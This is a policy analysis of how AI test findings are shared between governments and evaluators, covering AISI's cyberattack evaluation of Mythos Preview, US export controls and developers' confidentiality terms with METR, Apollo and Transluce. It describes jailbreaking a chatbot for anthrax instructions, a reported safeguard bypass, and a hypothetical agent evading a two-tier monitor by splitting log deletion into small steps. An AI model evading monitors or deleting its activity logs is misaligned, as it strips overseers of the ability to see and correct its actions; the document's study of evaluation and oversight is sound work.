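The second test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from the first reconnaissance to a complete takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a separate simulation of an attack on industrial control equipment, but AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before that equipment.

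Suppose officials in Kenya, who had no access to the model, wanted to know how worried the country's banks should be. They could learn from the public findings that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks without human help once someone has given it a way in. They could also see that its performance was still rising when it reached the budget limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better. And they could pass on AISI's advice to install security updates promptly, restrict access and keep thorough logs.

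They could not learn how the model would fare against a well-defended bank. AISI did not know either, because its simulated networks had no human defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Anthropic's consent would not have provided this information, just as a company's consent cannot provide reasoning that a medicines reviewer never wrote down.

Fuller sharing might have filled other gaps. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, a small sample that is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI published no transcripts, which would show what the model did differently in the three successful runs and which defences stopped it in the other seven. With the transcripts, the Kenyan officials could tell banks which weaknesses to fix first. AISI also published nothing in this evaluation about the model's safeguards or its abilities in biology,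 and did not say whether it had tested them.

That last omission makes the public account harder to use. In 2024 AISI said it was withholding its biology findings. For Mythos Preview it made no declaration of the kind that WHO requires from companies, so readers cannot tell whether a subject was untested or its result was kept secret. Secret results are a real possibility, since the New York Times reports that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

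The newspaper also agreed not to name a chatbot from which its reporter had watched AISI staff extract instructions for making anthrax, after thousands of automated attempts. Readers still learned that the attack worked and roughly how. An institute could share findings with a cautious government in much the same way, though a regulator deciding whether to allow a particular product would need the name more than anything else.

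Two months after the announcement, outsiders were still arguing about how capable the model was, and some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) set out to compile all the public evidence. A government with the full findings would not have had to piece the answer together.

The April results were also soon out of date. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, a newer version of Mythos later completed all of AISI's attack simulations. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. A foreign official reassured by the model's earlier failure in the industrial simulation would soon have been wrong. AISI published the newer result, but it had no duty to alert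 governments that had relied on the older one, as WHO does when it suspends a prequalified medicine.

### Agreements between institutes

A government without its own access might hope to get AISI's fuller findings through an agreement between institutes. AISI has shared such findings under the British-American memorandum at least once, in June 2024. Other agreements seem mainly to cover methods and general research.

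Australia is a good test because it is a close ally with its own institute. It signed a memorandum with Britain in May 2026. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries aim to share information on "emerging AI capabilities and risks" and on the best ways to test AI systems, and to carry out joint research. The quoted phrase is broad enough to include the full results on Mythos Preview, but the overview does not mention findings on named models or information supplied by developers in confidence. If AISI's contract with Anthropic requires the company's permission for onward sharing, the memorandum would not remove that requirement.

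Both countries also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. As its name suggests, the network is mainly concerned with how to test models well. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft says it plans to use the network to promote shared priorities and testing methods. It also plans research and evaluation with other institutes around the world, but does not promise to share the British or American findings on its models with them.

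Kenya's officials could use shared methods to interpret published scores and eventually to run similar tests themselves. The methods also belong largely to the institutes, so developers have less reason to object to sharing them. But even if people in Nairobi had known how to run the 32-step simulation, they could not have used it to find out what Mythos Preview did in it, because they had no access to the model.

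### Models that anyone can test

None of this applies to open-weight models. Anyone can download their weights, so an institute can test them without getting access or secrets from the developer. CAISI could therefore publish its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models without a confidentiality agreement. The British-American memorandum likewise envisaged a joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, and the international network used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 for its first joint test.

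With these models, a second government can repeat the test instead of relying on the first government's account. Both can use the same file, so there is little doubt that they are testing the same model, and the second government can also run the test in Swahili or with a larger budget. A government that cannot run tests would still benefit from another institute's detailed report. That institute can send the transcripts without asking the developer, although it might withhold its private test questions or a working method of attack.

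Many closed models fall in between, because the public can use them through a website or a programming interface but cannot download them. In 2024, the two institutes tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, which were already available to OpenAI's customers, for comparison with the new Claude model. An institute that uses only public access receives no confidential information from the developer, so it should have more freedom to share what it finds. The developer's consent matters most for unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and internal details like those Anthropic and OpenAI provided in 2025.

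### What developers have offered other governments

Anthropic has been the most explicit about working with governments beyond Britain and the United States. Anthropic (2026) promised in its announcement of a memorandum with Australia to share its findings on "emerging model capabilities and risks" with the country's AI Safety Institute and to take part in joint evaluations. It compared this to its arrangements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, and said that early access and technical information had helped those governments form an independent view.

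The signed memorandum, published by the Australian Government (2026), is more modest. It refers to "technical exchanges and collaborations" that promote a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. It has no legal effect and contains no promise to hand over findings, but it lets the two sides make separate arrangements, which could include a confidentiality agreement. There is a similar difference in Japan. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) summarises the agreement with Anthropic as an exchange of information and good practice on evaluation methods. The summary does not include early access to models.

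Even on the more generous reading, Anthropic offered Australia its own findings and a place in joint tests, but did not offer to let AISI share AISI's findings. A company that briefs a government directly can choose what to emphasise, much as a drug manufacturer could if it sent South Africa a summary of its trials instead of the European agency's report. A joint evaluation would give Australia more independence, provided it had enough qualified testers.

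A government that negotiates with a developer also lacks the certainty that WHO gets from its fixed consent form. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, but by then there was already a newer version that it could not use.

OpenAI's published statements are less specific. In a security paper for its programme of partnerships with other countries, OpenAI wrote that working closely with the US government "best advances democratic AI". This general statement of loyalties does not settle who may read a test report, but it suggests that OpenAI would want Washington's approval before it let AISI send sensitive findings to a third country. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have not addressed that exact question, and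 their silence should not count as a refusal.

Britain is not guaranteed access to new models either. AISI reportedly did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* gives no confirmed reason. The British government replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model the week before. An agreement to cooperate evidently does not commit a developer to supply every new version, and an institute that has not tested a model has no findings on it to share. Developers are also not always free to decide who gets access. In June, the US government used export restrictions to cut off foreign users of Mythos 5.

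## How the US government restricted findings and model access in 2026

In 2026, the US government took several steps to control who could use or examine the most capable American models, including export restrictions that cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 in June. A government can separately restrict the publication of test findings, the private sharing of findings with other governments, and foreign testers' access to the model.

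| Date in 2026 | US government action | Publication of findings | Sharing findings with other governments | Foreign testers' access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on AI and security | Makes cyber benchmarking classified | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| By 9 June | Reported instruction to CAISI | Paused | Not mentioned | Unaffected |
| 12–30 June | Export-control directive to Anthropic | Unaffected | Not mentioned | Licence needed for two models |
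| September | Reported request to Anthropic and OpenAI | Unaffected | Not mentioned | Delayed until US testing is complete |
| October | Reported reversal of that request | Unaffected | Not mentioned | Allowed before release |

None of these actions expressly prohibited an institute from sending its findings to another government. Any effect on sharing was indirect, through what institutes could test and what officials classified.

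### The executive order and the halt to publication

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which called for a classified process to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence.

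The order does not mention foreign governments. It links trusted partners to protecting critical infrastructure, so it is unclear whether a foreign testing institute could qualify.

Officials share the classified assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, points out that developers may learn little about how the government evaluated their models. This would make consent awkward, because a government might ask a company to approve sharing a report that the company had not read. A medicines manufacturer at least knows what the reviewers asked, because it had to answer their questions.

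A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal relied on unnamed sources and identified the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials involved. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other American agencies.

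Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and another White House official on 26 June to ask that CAISI resume publication (letter reproduced in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help American researchers and developers, and he praised CAISI for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He supported the National Security Agency's role and asked for publication only "to the extent possible".

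The halt probably hurts foreign governments more than it hurts American agencies, which can still see the results. Any capable institute can test DeepSeek's open models itself, but a public report may be the only American finding on a closed American model that most governments ever see.

The White House has also kept the testing framework secret. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies invited to take part would know the details. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A foreign government that received an American score might therefore not know what the test measured or which result would have caused concern.

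### The export-control directive

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

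An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said another company had claimed it could bypass the safeguards on Mythos. The government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger, saying the company had seen evidence only of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same minor flaws without any trick.

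Several bodies, including AISI, had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, so Britain probably had its own evidence on this dispute. Most other governments could only compare Anthropic's claims with those of American officials, even though their citizens had lost access to the models overnight.

Members of Congress did not have the evidence either. In a letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked Commerce for the technical evaluations behind the directive. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members pressed him, he said CAISI did the department's assessment work, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce had apparently justified a worldwide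 restriction with an evaluation finding that it did not let the people affected read.

The restriction lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to "proactively detect and address security risks".

Read literally, the directive barred AISI's British staff from the two models during those 18 days unless Anthropic obtained a licence. It did not mention the reports they had already written.

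### Mythos 5.1 and the order of testing

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a limited group of American organisations and did not give it to AISI beforehand. Comparable American bodies had access, according to a Financial Times report that The Next Web summarised. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners.

A likely explanation emerged on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) recounts a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

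AISI had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month. This may be consistent with the policy if the Americans had finished their own tests first, because the request concerned the order of testing and still allowed AISI to test. But if the American tests ended a day or two before a launch, AISI would have little time to find a problem that the developer could still fix.

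The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, so developers could again give AISI early access. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately replied when Reuters asked for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### The American centre in November

The centre expected to do much of the American testing was short of money and leadership, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November. The centre, by then called CAISSI, had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre had still not resumed publishing.

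Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the centre's findings could be altered or toned down to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

The story gives no example of a changed finding, but CAISSI's reporting line matters to any government that might rely on its work. A government that receives only CAISSI's conclusion, without the kind of questions and answers included in a full medicines report, would struggle to check whether political pressure affected that conclusion.

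### A willing developer and an unwilling government

Anthropic had worked with AISI on Fable 5 only a few months before it withheld Mythos 5.1. Most likely, the US government wanted it to wait, although Anthropic has not confirmed this and may have had its own reasons. If the government did want a delay, Anthropic's willingness to let AISI test its models was not enough to give AISI access.

WHO's model letters do not cover government restrictions, because they do not involve the company's home government. When Zambia approved lenacapavir using a European assessment, the WHO procedure did not require Gilead, an American company, to ask the US government first. An AI developer could sign an equally broad letter for sharing findings and still be prevented by its government from acting on it.

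The September request does not seem to have had legal force, but the developers had good reason to take it seriously. The government had just shut off Anthropic's two newest models. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds a commercial motive, since being a trusted partner may help a company win government business.

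A company's home government has the most power before testing begins. If the US government persuades one American company to keep a model from AISI, AISI will have no findings on that model for Kenya to request. Once AISI has written its report, the US government has to persuade the British government not to share it, or find a law that applies to a document held in London.

### Whether export controls could cover a written report

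The main legal analyses of the June directive concern access to models. Their arguments can be extended to evaluation reports, but the result is uncertain.

American export law covers "technology", which includes information necessary to develop, produce or use certain items. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that this arguably includes some model output, such as material that would help someone carry out a cyberattack with controlled software or equipment. A transcript containing a working attack might then count as controlled technology, but it would be much harder to classify a headline finding that way, or a score such as 24 tasks solved out of 60.

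A central dispute about AI models is whether a foreigner's use of one over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export control. A bill before Congress would extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

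This objection would not help someone who emailed a transcript to Nairobi, because the information would clearly have left the country. So a report may be easier to control than a model in this respect, if its contents count as technology.

Publishing a report could exempt it from the export rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules exempt software that is already widely available. A report on AISI's public website would have a strong claim to similar treatment, but CAISSI's unpublished findings would not. Free speech is another possible defence. EFF, an American digital-rights group, argues that controls on AI models threaten free expression because code is speech. A written report is closer to ordinary speech than a model is, so an American author might have a stronger case.

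It is also unclear how far the rules would apply to a report outside the United States. The June directive covered "reexports", or transfers from one foreign country to another. If AISI's report contained controlled American technology, AISI might need an American licence to send it to Kenya. But British staff would have written the report in Britain using results from an American model, and the analyses of the directive do not establish whether such results would count as American technology.

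Commerce might be able to delay sharing without resolving any of this. It imposed the June restriction through an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence. Kessler said that other departments review licence applications but do not necessarily review these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the letters as a familiar tool but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. A similar letter about test data could lead a developer to withdraw its consent long before a court decided whether the letter was lawful.

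Lawyers disagree about how strong the government's legal position was, even for the models. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review called it "novel and uncertain". One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the main questions may remain unanswered.

### Classified findings

The US government can more reliably block the sharing of a report it wrote itself by classifying it, because the developer's consent is then not enough to release it. The government may still share a classified result with an ally that has suitable security arrangements, so Britain has a better chance of seeing one than Kenya does.

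The United States could not simply classify a report that AISI wrote from its own tests. It could have a say over parts of the report if AISI had used classified American test questions or included results that the US government had supplied in confidence. AISI could put this American material in a separate annex and share the rest without waiting for American approval.

The order's classified benchmarking covers cyber capabilities. The order does not settle how officials should treat findings about biology, or about safeguards that fail for reasons unrelated to cyberattacks. Officials may classify those findings under other rules, but a foreign government cannot tell from the order which kinds of findings it could expect to receive.

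### Security and outside scrutiny

The administration said it asked AISI to wait so that American systems could be made secure before developers shared the models with partners. This is a serious argument for a short delay. A model that can find unknown flaws in common software helps both attackers and defenders, and defenders need time to install patches. The June order also set up a clearinghouse to find such flaws and coordinate the patches. If a foreign institute leaked a working attack before the patches were ready, the damage could be considerable.

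The same argument does not justify keeping every finding secret for months. A score with no attack details gives an enemy little help, and delay should no longer be needed once defenders have repaired the flaws. Findings kept within the country can still leak. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

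Delaying foreign tests may also leave American products less secure, since AISI's reports have helped OpenAI improve its safeguards. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by The Next Web, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If the American institute always tests first, it could delay AISI, which is more likely to find a flaw.

In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) objects that outsiders cannot judge whether the evaluators are competent or their assumptions sound, so the public has to take the word of the White House and the companies. Londoño accepts that the government should withhold details that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model.

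RUSI similarly complains that the order lets the US government examine a model before any other state does, using a classified threshold. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, works under published legal powers. RUSI also expects restrictions on American models to push some countries towards open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. In comments quoted by The Next Web, McBride says foreign institutes that depend on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Better confidentiality terms would help with worries about leaks, but a government with this concern might object to sharing even if every recipient could keep the information confidential.

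## Confidentiality terms in developers' agreements with independent evaluators

AI developers have disclosed more about their agreements with private evaluators than about their testing contracts with AISI or CAISI. These evaluators are nonprofits and companies that use non-public material to examine a developer's models and safety work. Their agreements are probably the best public evidence of the disclosure terms developers will accept, although a nonprofit in California is a very different recipient from a foreign government.

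### From a veto to redactions

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, worked under several sets of terms in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and told METR how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved what non-public information could appear in the public report.

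Anthropic had more control over a later review of its August 2026 Risk Report, the company's account of the dangers its models might pose. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions.

Anthropic gave up the veto in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with nearly the same internal tools as the company's own risk team. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. It says it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious users and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

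Anthropic also uses the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators. Both have less access than METR and narrower publication rights, so a government that asked for METR's terms would be asking for the most generous terms Anthropic has offered anyone.

### What Anthropic removed in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

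According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which could include nearly everything an evaluator learns while working inside the company.

METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing text. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. WHO's rule on declaring hidden text has a similar purpose, but the company writes that declaration, whereas METR had read the full evidence and had no stake in hiding it. METR also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret, so a list of what was withheld can be incomplete.

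A government could not easily make up for the missing evidence by trusting METR's judgement. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so evaluators' conclusions rest on judgements that outsiders cannot check. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second government with the full evidence might reasonably have reached a different view, as South African reviewers did with European medicines.

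The public version of Anthropic's August report was worded more firmly than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A foreign official with only the public version would have taken the answer to be a fairly firm "no", although the company considered it a close call.

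Evaluators have also received questions and answers like those medicines regulators ask for. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI says it has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In November 2026 it announced agreements under which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

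The evaluators have described some of the terms in more detail. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff, nearly the same tools as Anthropic's risk team | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations |
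| What the developer may remove | Any non-public information, in the November assessment | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | Information from staff discussions needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
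| May the evaluator disclose the effect of redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Apollo's ban on removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable is useful but may be hard to enforce. Most unfavourable findings about an unreleased model also contain confidential information, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality instead. The attestation rule, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes from Apollo, is more unusual. For example, if an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor often fails, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

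Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the most restrictive of these terms. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and it decides on each request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and it can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

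METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire studies how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, so its terms are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would accept from an outside examiner.

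### How evaluators protect what they learn

Developers who share confidential information with METR also rely on how METR handles it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. WHO's undertakings do not describe working practices in this much detail.

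In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. A developer could fairly ask how a small government office would cope with the same attackers.

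### Unredacted findings and governments

No public clause appears to allow an evaluator to give unredacted findings to a government, at home or abroad. The full contracts do not seem to be public, and they may contain an exception for disclosures that a court or law requires, as WHO's participation agreement does.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI names one recipient for Transluce's complete findings, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI therefore accepts that an unredacted version can exist and go to a named recipient outside its management. But the committee belongs to the foundation behind OpenAI, so this is weak evidence that the company would accept a ministry as a second recipient.

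On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report on the company's research. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide either the unredacted report or the missing information. White called the information "highly commercially sensitive" and said it could accelerate other developers. He accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and said the company was still assessing the trade-off.

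This is the clearest known case of a developer refusing to show a foreign public body an unredacted evaluation. Parliamentary committees normally publish the evidence they receive, so the case is not quite a test of sharing between AI institutes. The letter does not mention a confidential reading or a signed undertaking, so Anthropic may never have considered a more protected form of access.

The refusal is surprising because Anthropic gave AISI details of its safeguards in 2025. A leak of those details could have helped people misuse the company's models, whereas the information missing from METR's report would mainly have helped competitors. Anthropic may guard its research methods more closely than the weaknesses in its safeguards, or it may trust AISI's security staff more than a committee of politicians. It also had a reason to share the weaknesses with AISI, which could help fix them.

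### One weakness under both sets of terms

Suppose a developer uses two programs to monitor its AI agents. One costs little to run and gives every action a suspicion score out of 100. The other costs more and examines only the actions that score above 60. An evaluator finds that an agent can delete its own activity log by splitting the deletion into ten small steps, none of which scores above 40. The method works in 18 of 50 trials. The evaluator cannot properly explain this finding without describing the two programs and the cut-off, details that a competitor could copy or an attacker could exploit.

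If METR's staff found the weakness at Anthropic, they could see the cut-off, the trial records and probably the code. Anthropic could remove the explanation from METR's report because publishing it would help attackers and competitors. The public might read that METR had found a way past the monitoring that worked in about a third of trials, and that Anthropic had removed the details. If Anthropic also redacted the success rate, readers would know only that a weakness existed and that METR's conclusion depended on evidence they could not see.

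If Apollo found a flaw in an OpenAI monitor, what it could publish would depend partly on how it learned each detail. If an engineer mentioned the monitor's cut-off informally, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation or its own tests before publishing the number. OpenAI could still ask Apollo to remove the number as confidential, and to delay the report while engineers fixed the monitor.

If the weakness appeared only in tests of an internal model, however, Transluce could not publish the finding under its terms, even with every technical detail removed. The foundation's safety committee would still receive it.

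In all of these cases, a foreign government would see only what the public sees, unless it had its own arrangement with the developer. Officials in Kenya could learn that the monitoring sometimes fails, but not whether splitting an action into steps would also defeat the monitor on an agent their tax office uses. The evaluator would know the answer, but any ordinary duty of confidentiality would prevent it from telling them. Britain might already know how the monitor works if the developer had briefed AISI, but it would still lack the evaluator's trial records.

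### A chosen examiner

Anthropic's terms with METR show some willingness to be examined. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic might have preferred to keep that conclusion quiet, but it had agreed to terms that gave it no veto.

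Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also points to close social ties between the two organisations' staff and argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, which did not remove either problem.

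OpenAI's pilot gives this objection more weight. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources. By December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo could at least complain in public, because OpenAI had agreed to let it explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

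A developer takes a fairly small risk when it admits six people, keeps the evidence on its own computers and can end the arrangement. It would have much less control over a report sent to the Kenyan or Australian government, because it could not approve the officials who read it or take back what they had learned. Developers would therefore probably not give a foreign government terms as generous as METR's, unless that government could offer protections that a nonprofit cannot, such as criminal penalties for officials who leak.

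## What the cases share, where they differ, and what an AI consent letter would say

A medicines company that signs WHO's consent letter usually wants permission to sell its product in the country that will receive the report, but an AI developer asked to sign a similar letter may already have customers there.

In March 2025, the AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information with one another about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The table compares that agreement with the arrangements in medicines and AI testing.

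| Case | Who wrote the findings | Who must agree | What the recipient promises | What the company gains | What follows refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO procedure for prequalified products | WHO | Company, plus the ingredient supplier for its own secrets | To use the report only for registration and keep it confidential | A faster decision | Ordinary national review |
| WHO procedure for other approved products | Reference agency | Company and agency | The same | A faster decision | Ordinary national review |
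| South Africa's abridged review | Reference agency | Holder of the foreign approval | No special undertaking in the 2024 guideline | A faster decision | Full review |
| FDA sharing with foreign regulators | FDA | FDA, plus the company for most manufacturing secrets | To keep the information confidential | Little directly | FDA may send the rest |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | EU's AI Office | European Commission | Adequate confidentiality | Nothing directly | Commission may still share |
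| AISI and its American counterpart | Either institute | Unclear, because the contracts are secret | Not public | Expert help in finding flaws | Institute may get no access |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Anthropic, for non-public information | To respect Anthropic's redactions | Outside support for its safety claims | Public sees a redacted report |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Company that supplies the information | To use it only for listed safety and security purposes | Other members' information | Company keeps its information |

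Most recipients make much the same confidentiality promise, and in practice most would receive no more reports if they broke it. The wording of the promise is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for AI. The cases differ much more in what the company gains by agreeing to share and what it loses by refusing.

### Rewards for consent

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale on 1 September 2026 but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). tbreak, an Emirati technology site, noted that the United Arab Emirates was on Anthropic's list of supported countries. If the UAE government had wanted AISI's findings on Fable, it would have had no pending application to delay.

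Few laws change this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 listed self-assessment as a method, while only 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party. A company that can comply by assessing itself does not need to release an institute's report.

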